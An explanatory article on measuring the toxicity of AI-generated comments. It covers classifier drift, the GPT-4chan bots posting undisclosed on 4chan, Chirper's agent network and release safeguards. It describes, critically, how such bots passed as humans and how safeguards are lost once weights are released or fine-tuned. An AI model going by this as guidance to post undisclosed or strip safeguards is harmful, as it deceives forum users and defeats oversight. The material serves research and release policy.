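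To preserve some of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues released those for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original sources. They can use it to check old results and to compare another classifier's scores with Perspective's on the same texts. A method for converting one classifier's scores to the other's, if based on human comments, might still fail on generated ones, for the same reasons that error rates can differ between them.

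The alternatives to Perspective also have problems. Detoxify is a fixed download, so its scores won't drift, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labels and has many of their biases. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model name users request always points to the latest version, so its scores could change without warning, as Perspective's did. Systems such as Google's ShieldGemma score text against a written policy, so the scores depend on how the policy is worded. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change corrected many false alarms but also made real abuse easier to miss.

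### What a sound comparison needs

Researchers should score the human and generated comments on the same date, with the same version of the same classifier. They should also publish the comments with their scores, or at least keep them, so that others can repeat the scoring with a different tool.

Researchers should report results at several thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one 82.9% of the time, yet it missed three-quarters of the toxic texts at the threshold in use. Many of those texts must have scored just below the threshold. Using a single threshold can also make two classifiers seem to disagree when they don't. Yue and Vance measured how much toxicity rises as an article's comment section doubles in size. At their usual settings, Detoxify and a second classifier produced estimates of 0.15 and 1.58 points. When both flagged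 the same share of comments, the estimates were 0.32 and 0.34. In a study of a comment generator, a researcher could set each classifier to flag, say, 10% of the human comments, then compare the shares of generated comments that the classifiers flag.

No choice of threshold reveals whether the classifier errs more on one group, so people have to label a random sample from each. A single accuracy figure for the pooled sample isn't enough. In the invented example at the start of this section, the classifier is right about 89% of the time overall and still produces a false gap of six points. A better method corrects each group separately:

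$$\hat{q} = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - y_i)$$

Here $m$ is the share of all the group's comments that the classifier flags, and $n$ is the number of comments that people label. For each labelled comment, $z_i$ is 1 if people judge it toxic and $y_i$ is 1 if the classifier flags it. On average, the estimate equals the rate people would find by labelling every comment, however poor the classifier is. In the example, the labels would raise the generated comments' rate from 14% to about 20% and leave the human comments' rate at 20%.

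The correction requires a manageable amount of labelling. With 500 labelled comments in each group, the corrected difference in the example has a margin of error of about four points, small enough to rule out the false gap of six. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 2,000 per group. Yue and Vance's method, which picks the most informative comments for people to label, needed about a thousand labels in total to rule out Claude Haiku's rising trend.

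Raters should see the article or parent comment for both human and generated comments. Crowd workers who saw the parent comment called 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for workers who saw the replies alone. That sixfold difference is larger than most of the gaps between human and generated comments in the studies above, so showing context for only one group could determine which group appears more toxic. Raters shouldn't know which comments a model wrote, and several people should rate each comment. Where a forum uses a dialect or reclaimed words, some of the raters should come from the communities that use them, and the researchers should report how often those raters disagree.

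## What happened when generated comments reached real platforms

Readers of a live forum, unlike people who rate comments for a study, usually don't know that a model may have written some of the comments. Researchers also rarely score the generated comments afterwards. As a result, the best-documented cases show more about how readers noticed generated comments than about how toxic those comments were compared with human ones.

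### GPT-4chan and its training data

GPT-4chan was trained on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published 134.5 million posts written on the board between June 2016 and November 2019. 4chan permanently deletes old threads, so the researchers checked the board every five minutes and copied each thread from 4chan's archive once it was no longer active. They failed to retrieve about 6% of threads, apparently because volunteer moderators had removed them.

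Perspective scored 37% of the posts above 0.5 for TOXICITY, 36% for INFLAMMATORY, and 35% for INSULT. For comparison, crowd workers considered about 8% of the comments in Civil Comments toxic.

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on these posts. GPT-J is a base model, so it had no safety training that could have made its posts milder. The project took about three months, according to the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022).

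Kilcher then had the model post on /pol/ without telling the people there. The Next Web gives the order of events:

1. One bot posted for 48 hours. /pol/ shows a flag for the country each user seems to be in, and Kilcher used a VPN that put the bot in the Seychelles.
2. During the second of those two days, nine more bots posted as well. The ten bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours.
3. Kilcher upgraded the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

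Kilcher, quoted in Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, said the 15,000 posts were more than 10% of everything posted on /pol/ that day. That is plausible, since Papasavva and colleagues counted an average of 112,300 posts a day in 2016–2019, and an additional 15,000 would be about 12% of the new total.

### How users noticed the bots

The ten bots wrote 15,000 posts a day, so each posted about once a minute, day and night. Users were confused at first, but the number of posts all over the board soon led them to suspect a bot. The Seychelles flag on the posts must have helped, because few users post from there. /pol/ gives each user a separate ID in every thread, so readers have few other ways to connect posts in different threads.

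The bot also left blank replies. People on /pol/ do this too, but they usually attach an image, which GPT-4chan couldn't do. In the data that Papasavva and colleagues collected, 2.3% of posts have no text, and the images aren't included. A model trained on such data could learn to leave the text empty without learning that an image usually accompanies it, so the blank replies may have been accurate imitation.

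None of these clues involved tone, and as far as the reports show, nobody caught the bot because it was too polite or too vicious for /pol/. Kilcher also said that most users never realised the other nine bots existed, though this is his own account and he built them.

After the bots stopped, users kept discussing them and what having AI on the site would mean. Kilcher said that "Seychelles" became slang on the board. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he called the project a "prank" and argued that it had little effect on people who already expect bots and foul language.

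That may be true, but it needs checking, because a bot's insult can provoke a human insult in return and the bots posted in 7,000 threads. A researcher could compare human replies to the bots with human replies to other people in the same threads. Kilcher logged the bots' interactions and offered the log to researchers, so the data for this existed.

### Imitation, but no evidence of amplification

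No published study appears to have compared the toxicity of GPT-4chan's posts with that of /pol/. Kilcher said that the model "perfectly encapsulated" the board's offensiveness, nihilism and distrust. Mellor (2022), writing in *Fortune*, describes the bots as parroting what they had learned, and *Automated Trolling*, a case study from the University of Pittsburgh, describes them as feeding the board's language back to it. These accounts all describe imitation and include no toxicity scores, so the case is not evidence that fine-tuning amplified the toxicity of /pol/.

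The published 37% can't serve as the baseline for a new measurement either, because it dates from January 2020 and Perspective's scores have since changed. A researcher would have to score the bots' posts and human posts together, ideally with the human posts taken from the same threads. The bots were trained on posts written up to 2019 but were replying to people in 2022, so a comparison with the training posts could give a different result.

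A model can pass as a 4chan user without matching 4chan's toxicity. For *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), researchers asked a language model to rewrite /pol/ messages without the toxic content, then fine-tuned Google's Flash 8B on the result. They had another Google model, Gemini Pro 1.5, try to pick out the machine-written replies. It missed 4% of the replies by the original Flash 8B and 31% of those by the fine-tuned version. So although GPT-4chan fooled people for two days, that is only weak evidence of how toxic it was.

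Of the test results Kilcher published for GPT-4chan, he emphasised one on truthfulness. The model slightly outscored GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that all three models did worse than random guessing, because the questions are designed to mislead models that have learned popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning may have made GPT-4chan forget some of these and answer more randomly, and training on random characters might have raised its score even more.

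### Later models trained on 4chan

In *This is the worst AI ever*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, linked to the dataset, the code and the finished model. The model's release set off a dispute among AI researchers. Another developer, v2ray, later trained two newer models on other parts of 4chan, described in *GPT4chan Series Release*. The smaller one builds on Llama 3.1 8B and the larger one on a Mistral base model with 24 billion parameters. The training posts are mostly from 2023 and come from a selection of boards that excludes /pol/. v2ray gives no toxicity scores but advises users to moderate the models' output before posting it online.

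These models would be easier to study than GPT-4chan because the developer released both the full models and the separate adapters. A researcher could generate replies to the same 4chan threads with and without the adapter, then score them alongside the human replies. The results would apply to the included boards, which may be much milder than /pol/.

### Chirper, a social network of AI agents

Every user on Chirper, a site that resembles X, is a language model. Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied about 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents, from April 2023 to May 2024, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. Most agents started with a "backstory", a prompt describing a personality. They kept a memory of their past actions and repeatedly chose a new one from a list, such as posting, replying, liking or following another agent. Unlike models fine-tuned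 on comments, Chirper's agents get their roles from prompts.

Hashemi and Macy counted a post as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.5. They found that 9,813 agents, or 31%, had written at least one toxic post. That sounds like a lot, but an agent wrote about 219 posts on average. If every post had the same chance $p$ of being toxic, and every agent wrote 219 posts, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{219} = 0.31$$

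which gives a $p$ of only 0.17%. The true rate is probably higher, since some agents must have written many toxic posts. The paper's text doesn't give the share of posts that were toxic. An earlier study of the site, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), puts it below 3%, using the same threshold.

Both figures are far below the 37% on /pol/. Prompted agents can exceed human levels of toxicity, as Nudo and colleagues found on X, but those agents had a real person's tweets to imitate. Most of Chirper's agents had a short description, averaging 192 tokens.

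At rates this low, false alarms could make up a large share of the flagged posts, and nobody has checked how many were really toxic.

*Are you in a Masquerade?* found that a small share of accounts produced a considerable amount of toxic content, while Hashemi and Macy found that most toxic posts came from agents that each wrote a moderate number of them, much as in human networks. These findings can both be true. More than two-thirds of the agents wrote no toxic posts, so the toxic content came from a minority, but it was fairly spread out within that minority. Banning the few worst accounts would therefore leave most of the toxic posts in place.

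### Whether toxic posts got more attention

Hashemi and Macy measured engagement by adding up each post's likes, views and comments. Agents with at least one toxic post got more engagement on average than agents with none, but the difference was small (Cohen's $d$ = 0.20). If engagement followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen agent with a toxic post would get more engagement than one without about 56% of the time.

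Toxicity may not explain even that. An agent that posts often has more chances to write something toxic and to gain followers, so the "toxic" group probably includes many agents that simply posted often. At a rate of 0.17% per post, an agent with 50 posts has an 8% chance of at least one toxic post, while an agent with 1,000 posts has an 82% chance.

Comparing posts by the same agent avoids this problem. Among agents with at least one toxic post, 80% got slightly more engagement on their other posts than on their toxic ones. The remaining 20% got far more on their toxic posts, and Hashemi and Macy suggest that these agents could be "super-spreaders". Some may just have been lucky, because an agent whose only toxic post happened to attract attention would be in this group. A more reliable test would identify the super-spreaders from their posts in one half of the year and check whether their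 toxic posts also got more engagement in the other half.

The audience on Chirper was also made up of language model agents, so the results show which posts those agents viewed and liked. People might react to the same posts quite differently.

### Whether toxic agents followed each other

In human networks, toxic users tend to be connected to other toxic users. Hashemi and Macy measured this clustering with the assortativity coefficient. If $s$ is the share of links that join two accounts of the same kind (both toxic or both non-toxic) and $s_0$ is the share expected by chance, the coefficient is

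$$r = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

It is 0 when toxicity makes no difference to who follows whom, and 1 when toxic and non-toxic accounts never follow each other. The human figures come from an earlier study of discussions about news and about US midterm elections.

| Accounts counted as toxic | Chirper | People, midterms | People, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
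| At least four toxic posts | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.228 |

Clustering on Chirper was about half as strong as among people, but weak in both cases. If 31% of accounts are toxic and have 31% of the links, 57% of links would connect accounts of the same kind by chance. Chirper's coefficient of 0.064 raises this to 60%, and the human coefficient of 0.125 raises it to 63%.

Labelling errors could explain part of the gap between agents and people. An agent counted as toxic because of one wrongly labelled post has no particular reason to follow other toxic agents, so such errors pull the coefficient towards zero. Hashemi and Macy used the stricter definition in the second row to reduce this problem. With a minimum of eight toxic posts, Chirper's coefficient rose further, to 0.134.

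In the same paper, links between agents with at least four toxic posts and agents with none were 1.66 times as common as the sizes of the two groups would predict, and links within the groups were only 0.76 times as common. This could be because the toxic agents were unusually well connected, rather than because they preferred non-toxic ones. That would also reconcile these ratios with the coefficient, which allows for how many links each group has, as the ratios apparently don't. By a rough calculation, the toxic agents were about 16% of the accounts in this comparison but accounted for at least 40% of the follows given and received. This also supports the suspicion that toxic agents got more engagement because they were more active and better known.

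Over the year, agents that followed each other became more alike in what they posted. Toxicity could have spread in the same way, but the paper doesn't plot the toxic share of posts by month, which would show whether it did.

To test a simple way of reducing toxic posts, Hashemi and Macy also asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Half first got an instruction to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions, and these agents were 43% less willing to share it. The test measured the agents' answers, not what they went on to post. Still, the result is consistent with the SOLAR experiment, in which one sentence about toxic language in the prompt greatly changed the toxicity of a model's comments.

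### r/politics before and after ChatGPT

Chirper had no human users, but on most platforms people and models both write comments. Wang and colleagues studied whether this mix makes discussion on r/politics more or less hostile overall. Toxicity there fell slightly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

A simple comparison of the months before and after the release would mix up ChatGPT's influence with the time of year. Political arguments may cool down every winter once elections are over. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier:

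$$(Y_{\text{after, 2022}} - Y_{\text{before, 2022}}) - (Y_{\text{after, 2021}} - Y_{\text{before, 2021}})$$

Here $Y$ is the average score for a trait such as hostility, and "before" and "after" are the three months on either side of 30 November. If hostility fell by 0.001 in the first winter and by 0.005 in the second, the estimated effect would be −0.004. The researchers included only users who had commented in the second half of 2021 and compared each user's comments with that user's other comments, so the arrival of new, politer users could not produce the result.

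The estimates for hostility were −0.0039 among liberal-leaning users and −0.0043 among conservative-leaning users. For toxicity, they were −0.0022 and −0.0017, and neither was significant at the 5% level. The table splits the users further, with "active" meaning roughly the top 10% by number of comments.

| Trait | Mean score | Active liberals | Other liberals | Active conservatives | Other conservatives |
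|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 0.504 | −0.0042 | −0.0016 | −0.0049 | −0.0014 |
| Toxicity | 0.173 | −0.0020 | −0.0025 | −0.0017 | −0.0018 |
| Anger | 0.152 | −0.0010 | 0.0000 | −0.0015 | +0.0005 |

Anger hardly changed, and only the estimate for active conservatives was statistically significant. The changes in hostility were clearer but still tiny, about 3% of a standard deviation.

The average toxicity score fell by 0.002, as much as if one comment in 425 had gone from 0.90 to 0.05. Wang and colleagues make the drop sound larger by saying that it would move a median comment to the 20th percentile of its partisan group. This is true only because most comments score almost zero. Across the whole forum, the median score is 0.003 and a quarter of comments score 0.001 or less, so a drop of 0.002 moves a comment past many others that no reader could tell apart from it.

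### Why the study can't isolate the generated comments

Even a small share of generated comments could lower the average this much. If they had a mean toxicity of 0.05, replacing 1.6% of ordinary comments with them would lower the forum's average by 0.002. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they infer which comments came from a language model from writing style, rather than observing it directly. Their detector rated most comments as probably machine-written even before ChatGPT existed.

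One comment in the paper shows how poorly the detector separates generated comments from human ones. The person who posted it said openly that ChatGPT had written it, and the detector gave it a 13% chance of being human. The median for all comments was 16.5%, and a quarter scored below 1%. The detector therefore rated the ChatGPT comment about as likely to be human as a typical comment, and more likely than at least a quarter of the comments on the forum.

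Hostility also fell among comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT may have changed the forum's norms, with people becoming more civil because the comments around them were more civil. But the detector is so poor that the "human" group could contain many generated comments. The drop could also have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

The less active users' comments became longer and more predictable, so Wang and colleagues believe this group relied on ChatGPT most. Yet hostility fell about three times as much among the active users. If polite generated comments were directly responsible, the less active users should have shown the larger drop. A change in norms could explain the pattern, but so could anything else that made regular users calmer that winter. The paper also describes the fall in toxicity as concentrated among active users, but its estimates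 are about the same size in both groups. The estimates for the less active users are less certain because those users wrote fewer comments.

The design assumes that, without ChatGPT, the change from autumn to winter would have been the same in both years. But only the second autumn included midterm elections. To check for other causes, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of political slant with false release dates. With dates six months and a year too early, users seemed to move towards the centre. The researchers take this as evidence that the forum wasn't already polarising. But it also means the method can find an effect at a date when nobody had released a chatbot, and the same could happen with hostility.

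A platform could avoid most of these problems by recording which comments its users wrote with a built-in AI tool. Researchers could then score those comments and the human ones in the same threads, and compare the human replies to each kind. Without such records, the r/politics study can show only that the forum became very slightly less hostile around the time of ChatGPT's release.

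## Deciding whether and how to release a comment generator

Kilcher could switch off his bots but couldn't recall the model behind them, because people had already downloaded it. The developer of a comment generator can release the dataset of comments, the code for training and running the model, the model's weights, or a hosted service that people use through a website or an API. The choice determines which safeguards users can remove.

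### Which safeguards survive a release

An output filter scores each generated comment and blocks or replaces the toxic ones. Users of a hosted service can't remove the filter, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. They can also skip a temperature limit or the kind of steering Li and colleagues used, since neither is part of the weights.

| Safeguard | Dataset | Code | Weights | Hosted service |
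|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hostile comments before training | Lasts unless users add others | Users can skip it | Lasts until someone fine-tunes further | Lasts |
| Safety training after the comments | Absent | Users can skip it | Lasts until someone fine-tunes further | Lasts |
| Steering, output filter, temperature limit | Absent | Users can delete it | Users can leave it out | Lasts |
| Usage limits, logs, option to shut down | Absent | Absent | Absent | Lasts |

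Even the safeguards inside the weights are fragile, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

Releasing the dataset and the training code together comes close to releasing the weights if the base model is public, because anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the training. Kilcher announced GPT-4chan on Reddit as ykilcher, and his post linked to the dataset, the training code, the weights and a website for trying the model. He withheld only the code that ran the bots.

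### The dispute over GPT-4chan

Few of Kilcher's critics objected to training a model on 4chan posts. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer could understand building and testing the model, but not letting it make more than 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed and added that no ethics board would have approved exposing 4chan's users, many of them teenagers, to harmful content without their knowledge.

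Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan" on 21 June 2022, according to The Gradient. It had 360 signatures by 5 July. *Automated Trolling* describes the statement as a censure of the model's release, but the title refers to its deployment. Liang also wrote at the time that there are legitimate scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but that this deployment had none. *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, an opinion piece in Analytics India Magazine, objected to so many people condemning one independent researcher.

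Mellor reported that Kilcher defended the posting by saying it had started a discussion about bots. To defend the public download, Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He also pointed out that most sites require a login and that even 4chan had blocked him, so the weights alone wouldn't let anyone copy his experiment. He conceded that publishing more information always has some effect, but doubted that it was significant here.

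It is right to compare the model with what was already available, but GPT-4chan doesn't pass that test as easily as Kilcher suggested. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote the article in The Gradient, replied that releasing the weights and server code saved someone who can program but knows little about AI the first several steps. The model also produced hostile text without being prompted to. KCramer gave the online demo four harmless tweets and got offensive replies to three. One reply was a single racial slur, and another was an antisemitic conspiracy theory in response to a sentence about climate change.

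KCramer estimated from four trials that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are too few to support that number, since three toxic results out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Perspective scored 37% of /pol/ posts above 0.5, and at that rate about 11,000 of the bots' posts would have been toxic.

### Hugging Face's decision

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment inappropriate and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it. After much internal debate, Hugging Face still kept the model available because its documentation and Kilcher's video warned clearly about its problems, and because the company had disabled the widget that let people try the model on its page. Delangue argued that the model could help researchers study sites like 4chan, whose text is sometimes already in the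 pretraining data of large models. He also argued that it would draw attention to the risks of such models and to weaknesses in existing benchmarks.

Disabling the widget removed the hosted service, which was the easiest part to control, but left the weights available. Another user, smurtis, raised this in the discussion, arguing that the greater danger was automated posting by people who had the model itself.

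Hugging Face then rushed out a "gating" feature, which limits who can download a model, and soon afterwards disabled access completely. Under the notice on the page, using the model to generate harmful content on sites that prohibit bots counted as misuse. By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, and one user had put the weights on the Internet Archive. Nobody can tell from the download count how many people used the model or for what, although Kurenkov was sure that academics did not account for all the downloads.

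Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when gating wasn't ready. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face later said the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Kilcher could also have required people to email him for the weights, as he did for the logs of the bots' conversations. Oakden-Rayner suggested a stricter approach from medicine, where researchers may have to describe their project, sign an agreement and sometimes pass an ethics course before they get sensitive data.

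Models are hard to moderate partly because they are both collections of content and open-ended tools, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes. A moderator can read a forum post before judging it, but can't read everything a model might write. Hugging Face now lists several options for high-risk models: making them less visible, asking the developer to make them private, gating them or disabling access. These measures affect only the copy on Hugging Face, so they work best before anyone downloads the model.

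### The 2019 news-comment generator

Researchers had argued about comment generators three years earlier, over a much weaker model. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Read, Attend and Comment*, built DeepCom at Beihang University and Microsoft in Beijing. They trained it on comments from Yahoo! News and a Chinese news dataset. One network picks out the passages of an article that a reader might react to, and a second writes the comment. With $T$ as the headline, $B$ as the article's body, $S$ as the chosen passages and $C$ as the comment, the probability of choosing those passages and writing that comment is

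$$P(S \mid T, B)\,P(C \mid S, T)$$

The r/news model's keyword method follows the same plan of choosing a subject before writing.

The first version of the DeepCom paper, from September 2019, presented automatic comments as a way to start discussion on a new site and liven up articles with few comments. It didn't mention misuse. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that the technique's main uses seemed to be trolling and disinformation. The Register's reporter worried in *This won't end well* (2019) that bots could start toxic arguments with people, but judged DeepCom's comments too short and simple to provoke much reaction.

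Within days, Yang and colleagues added a passage on ethics. They acknowledged that readers expect people to write the comments on news, and that someone could fake comments on a large scale for political manipulation. They intended their system for a chatbot that would openly label its comments as automatic, and said the operator might need to monitor and post-process its output. They maintained that such research helps people understand a technology with both valuable and troubling uses. A Microsoft spokesperson called the September version a draft. The abstract in the paper's conference record still begins by calling automatic comments "beneficial for real applications".

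A promise to label generated comments applies only to the people who make it. Vice objected in *Microsoft Used Machine Learning to Make a Bot That Comments on News* that others could adapt the code without the label, then corrected the story because Microsoft had never shared the source code. This weakened the objection, since an imitator would have had to rebuild the system from the paper.

### Whether existing models make a release harmless

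In the impact statement of *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed and colleagues argue much as Kilcher does. They accept that people could use comment generators for scams or political manipulation, but say that their method doesn't fundamentally increase this risk, because the best language models can already write fake comments.

The statement's argument is convincing for fake comments in general. A current chatbot can write a plausible reply to any news story, and choosing keywords first mainly adds variety. But the statement doesn't discuss toxicity, and whether its argument holds for toxic comments depends on who uses the model.

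Releasing a comment generator gives a troll little extra ability to produce toxic text, because one sentence in the prompt was enough to make the "uncensored" SOLAR model write such text more often than a model that matches r/news probably would. The release might help the troll avoid detection, though, since fine-tuning on tweets made GPT-4o's posts much harder to detect.

The argument fails for someone who doesn't want toxic comments at all. Suppose a news site uses a model to write 10,000 comments, and 5% of human comments on similar stories are toxic. A fine-tuned model that matches that rate would write about 500 toxic comments without anyone asking for them. An ordinary chatbot with a rate of 0.5% would write about 50.

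In addition, the statement is about the method, whereas Ahmed and colleagues released a dataset and code. They note that Reddit comments are already public and that other training collections include them. But someone using those collections would still have to find the top-level comments, retrieve each linked article and pair the two. The researchers have already done that work, which makes it much easier to train a model that writes comments as hostile as those on r/news.

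The researchers removed usernames and other identifying or sensitive metadata, which protects commenters from casual identification. But they left the wording unchanged, so a search for a distinctive sentence could lead back to the original post. Some people also mention their job or home town in their comments. Rewording every comment would offer more protection but could change the hostility that the model learns. Removing usernames does not make the model less toxic, because it leaves that hostility in the comments.

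### What the remedies cost

Filtering the training comments is the most durable remedy for toxicity when a developer releases a model's weights. However, it can delete opinions along with insults and miss accusations that contain no rude words.

Filtering the output works on a hosted service but is less effective in heated threads. A common method is to generate ten drafts and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score. If each draft independently has a 20% chance of being hostile, all ten will be hostile about once in ten million attempts. If the chance is 90%, as it might be after a vicious comment, all ten will be hostile 35% of the time.

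These remedies can also make a model worse at writing the way some groups write. The main experiment on this, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), tested further training on non-toxic comments, two methods that steer the model while it writes (PPLM and GeDi), and the ten-draft filter. It used GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

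For the first three, the researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a higher number means it predicts the text less well. The tweets in African-American English had the same meanings as those in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

| Harmless tweets | Original GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
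|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 62 | 156 (2.5 times) | 133 (2.1 times) | 95 (1.5 times) |
| African-American English | 193 | 540 (2.8 times) | 425 (2.2 times) | 328 (1.7 times) |
| Mentioning minority identities | 129 | 425 (3.3 times) | 555 (4.3 times) | 384 (3.0 times) |

Xu and colleagues report disproportionately large increases for both African-American English and identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". The table clearly supports this for identity terms. For African-American English, the increase is much larger in absolute terms but only slightly larger in proportion, because GPT-2 was already three times worse at predicting those tweets.

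Two other tests give stronger evidence on dialect. Turning up GeDi's strength raised the ratio of its perplexity on African-American English to its perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. Crowd workers also compared each detoxified model's text with the original GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Quality was consistently lower for African-American English prompts, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. The ten-draft filter did little to reduce toxicity, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt.

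The researchers blame the toxicity classifiers' training data, in which harmless text in African-American English or about minorities is too often labeled toxic. Ghimire still found dialect bias in toxic-bert in 2025, and Chance and Chang found in 2026 that newer moderation systems still misjudge reclaimed slurs. Those tests covered classifiers, not detoxified generators, but a filter that relies on a biased classifier will probably pass the bias on. The ten-draft method could make the bias extreme. If the classifier always scored one dialect as more toxic, the method would keep a comment in that dialect only when all ten drafts used it.

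Limiting temperature requires no classifier, so it avoids this bias. It can still suppress a dialect, because a low temperature makes uncommon outputs rarer. If a model has a 10% chance of writing in a dialect and the choice happens in one step, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance to about 1%. A low temperature can also make replies more hostile in threads where hostility is the most likely response. A developer who sets a low temperature for safety should test the model on heated threads and check that it still writes in the forum's dialects.

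### When the law requires disclosure

Labelling a comment as AI-written tells readers that no person is behind it, but doesn't make it less toxic. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act sets the main disclosure duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The table combines the summaries in Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

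| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text in a machine-readable way, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking, for systems on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

All of these dates have passed. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Text generated before 2 August needs no retroactive label. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the European Commission adopted guidelines on these duties on 20 July.

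A bot that replies to forum users seems to fall under the first duty, and its developer under the marking duty. The public-interest duty is less certain to apply, because it covers text published to inform the public, and a one-line joke under a news story may not count. *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (Montti, 2026) lists four exemptions for publishers.

A machine-readable mark on generated comments is hard to enforce once the model's weights are public. If the program adds the mark while choosing words, someone running the model on their own computer can switch it off, as they could an output filter.

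California's duty is narrower. Section 17941 of its Business and Professions Code, as enacted, took effect on 1 July 2019 and prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this section. The rule would not cover a bot that only insults people, without trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

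### What a release report should state

GPT-4chan's documentation warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech, racism and other offensive text. The warning was honest, but a developer can't estimate how many toxic comments to expect from a list of possible harms. The estimate requires four pieces of information, shown here with invented figures.

| Item | What to state | Example |
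|---|---|---|
| Source level | Mean and share above a threshold for the training comments, and whether moderators had already removed some | Mean 0.18, with 4% above 0.7, after moderation |
| Output level | The same measures for generated comments, with and without safeguards | 0.17 and 4% without a filter; 0.12 and 0.5% with one |
| Sampling settings | Prompt, temperature at each step, and any limit on unlikely words | Article text only, temperature 1, no limit |
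| Scorer | Classifier, version, date, and error rates on human and generated comments | Detoxify, exact version, December 2026, 500 comments per group labelled by people |

The toxicity level without safeguards matters most to anyone who downloads the weights, because they will run the model without those safeguards. In the example, a user who knew only the filtered figure would expect 50 highly toxic comments in 10,000 but get 400.

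Even with the right settings, a single average toxicity score isn't enough. The developer should report scores for calm and heated threads separately, and repeat the measurements at every temperature that users can choose. Reporting the model's scores from before fine-tuning would also help.

With Perspective about to close, a developer who uses it now should score the same comments with a second classifier that will remain available.
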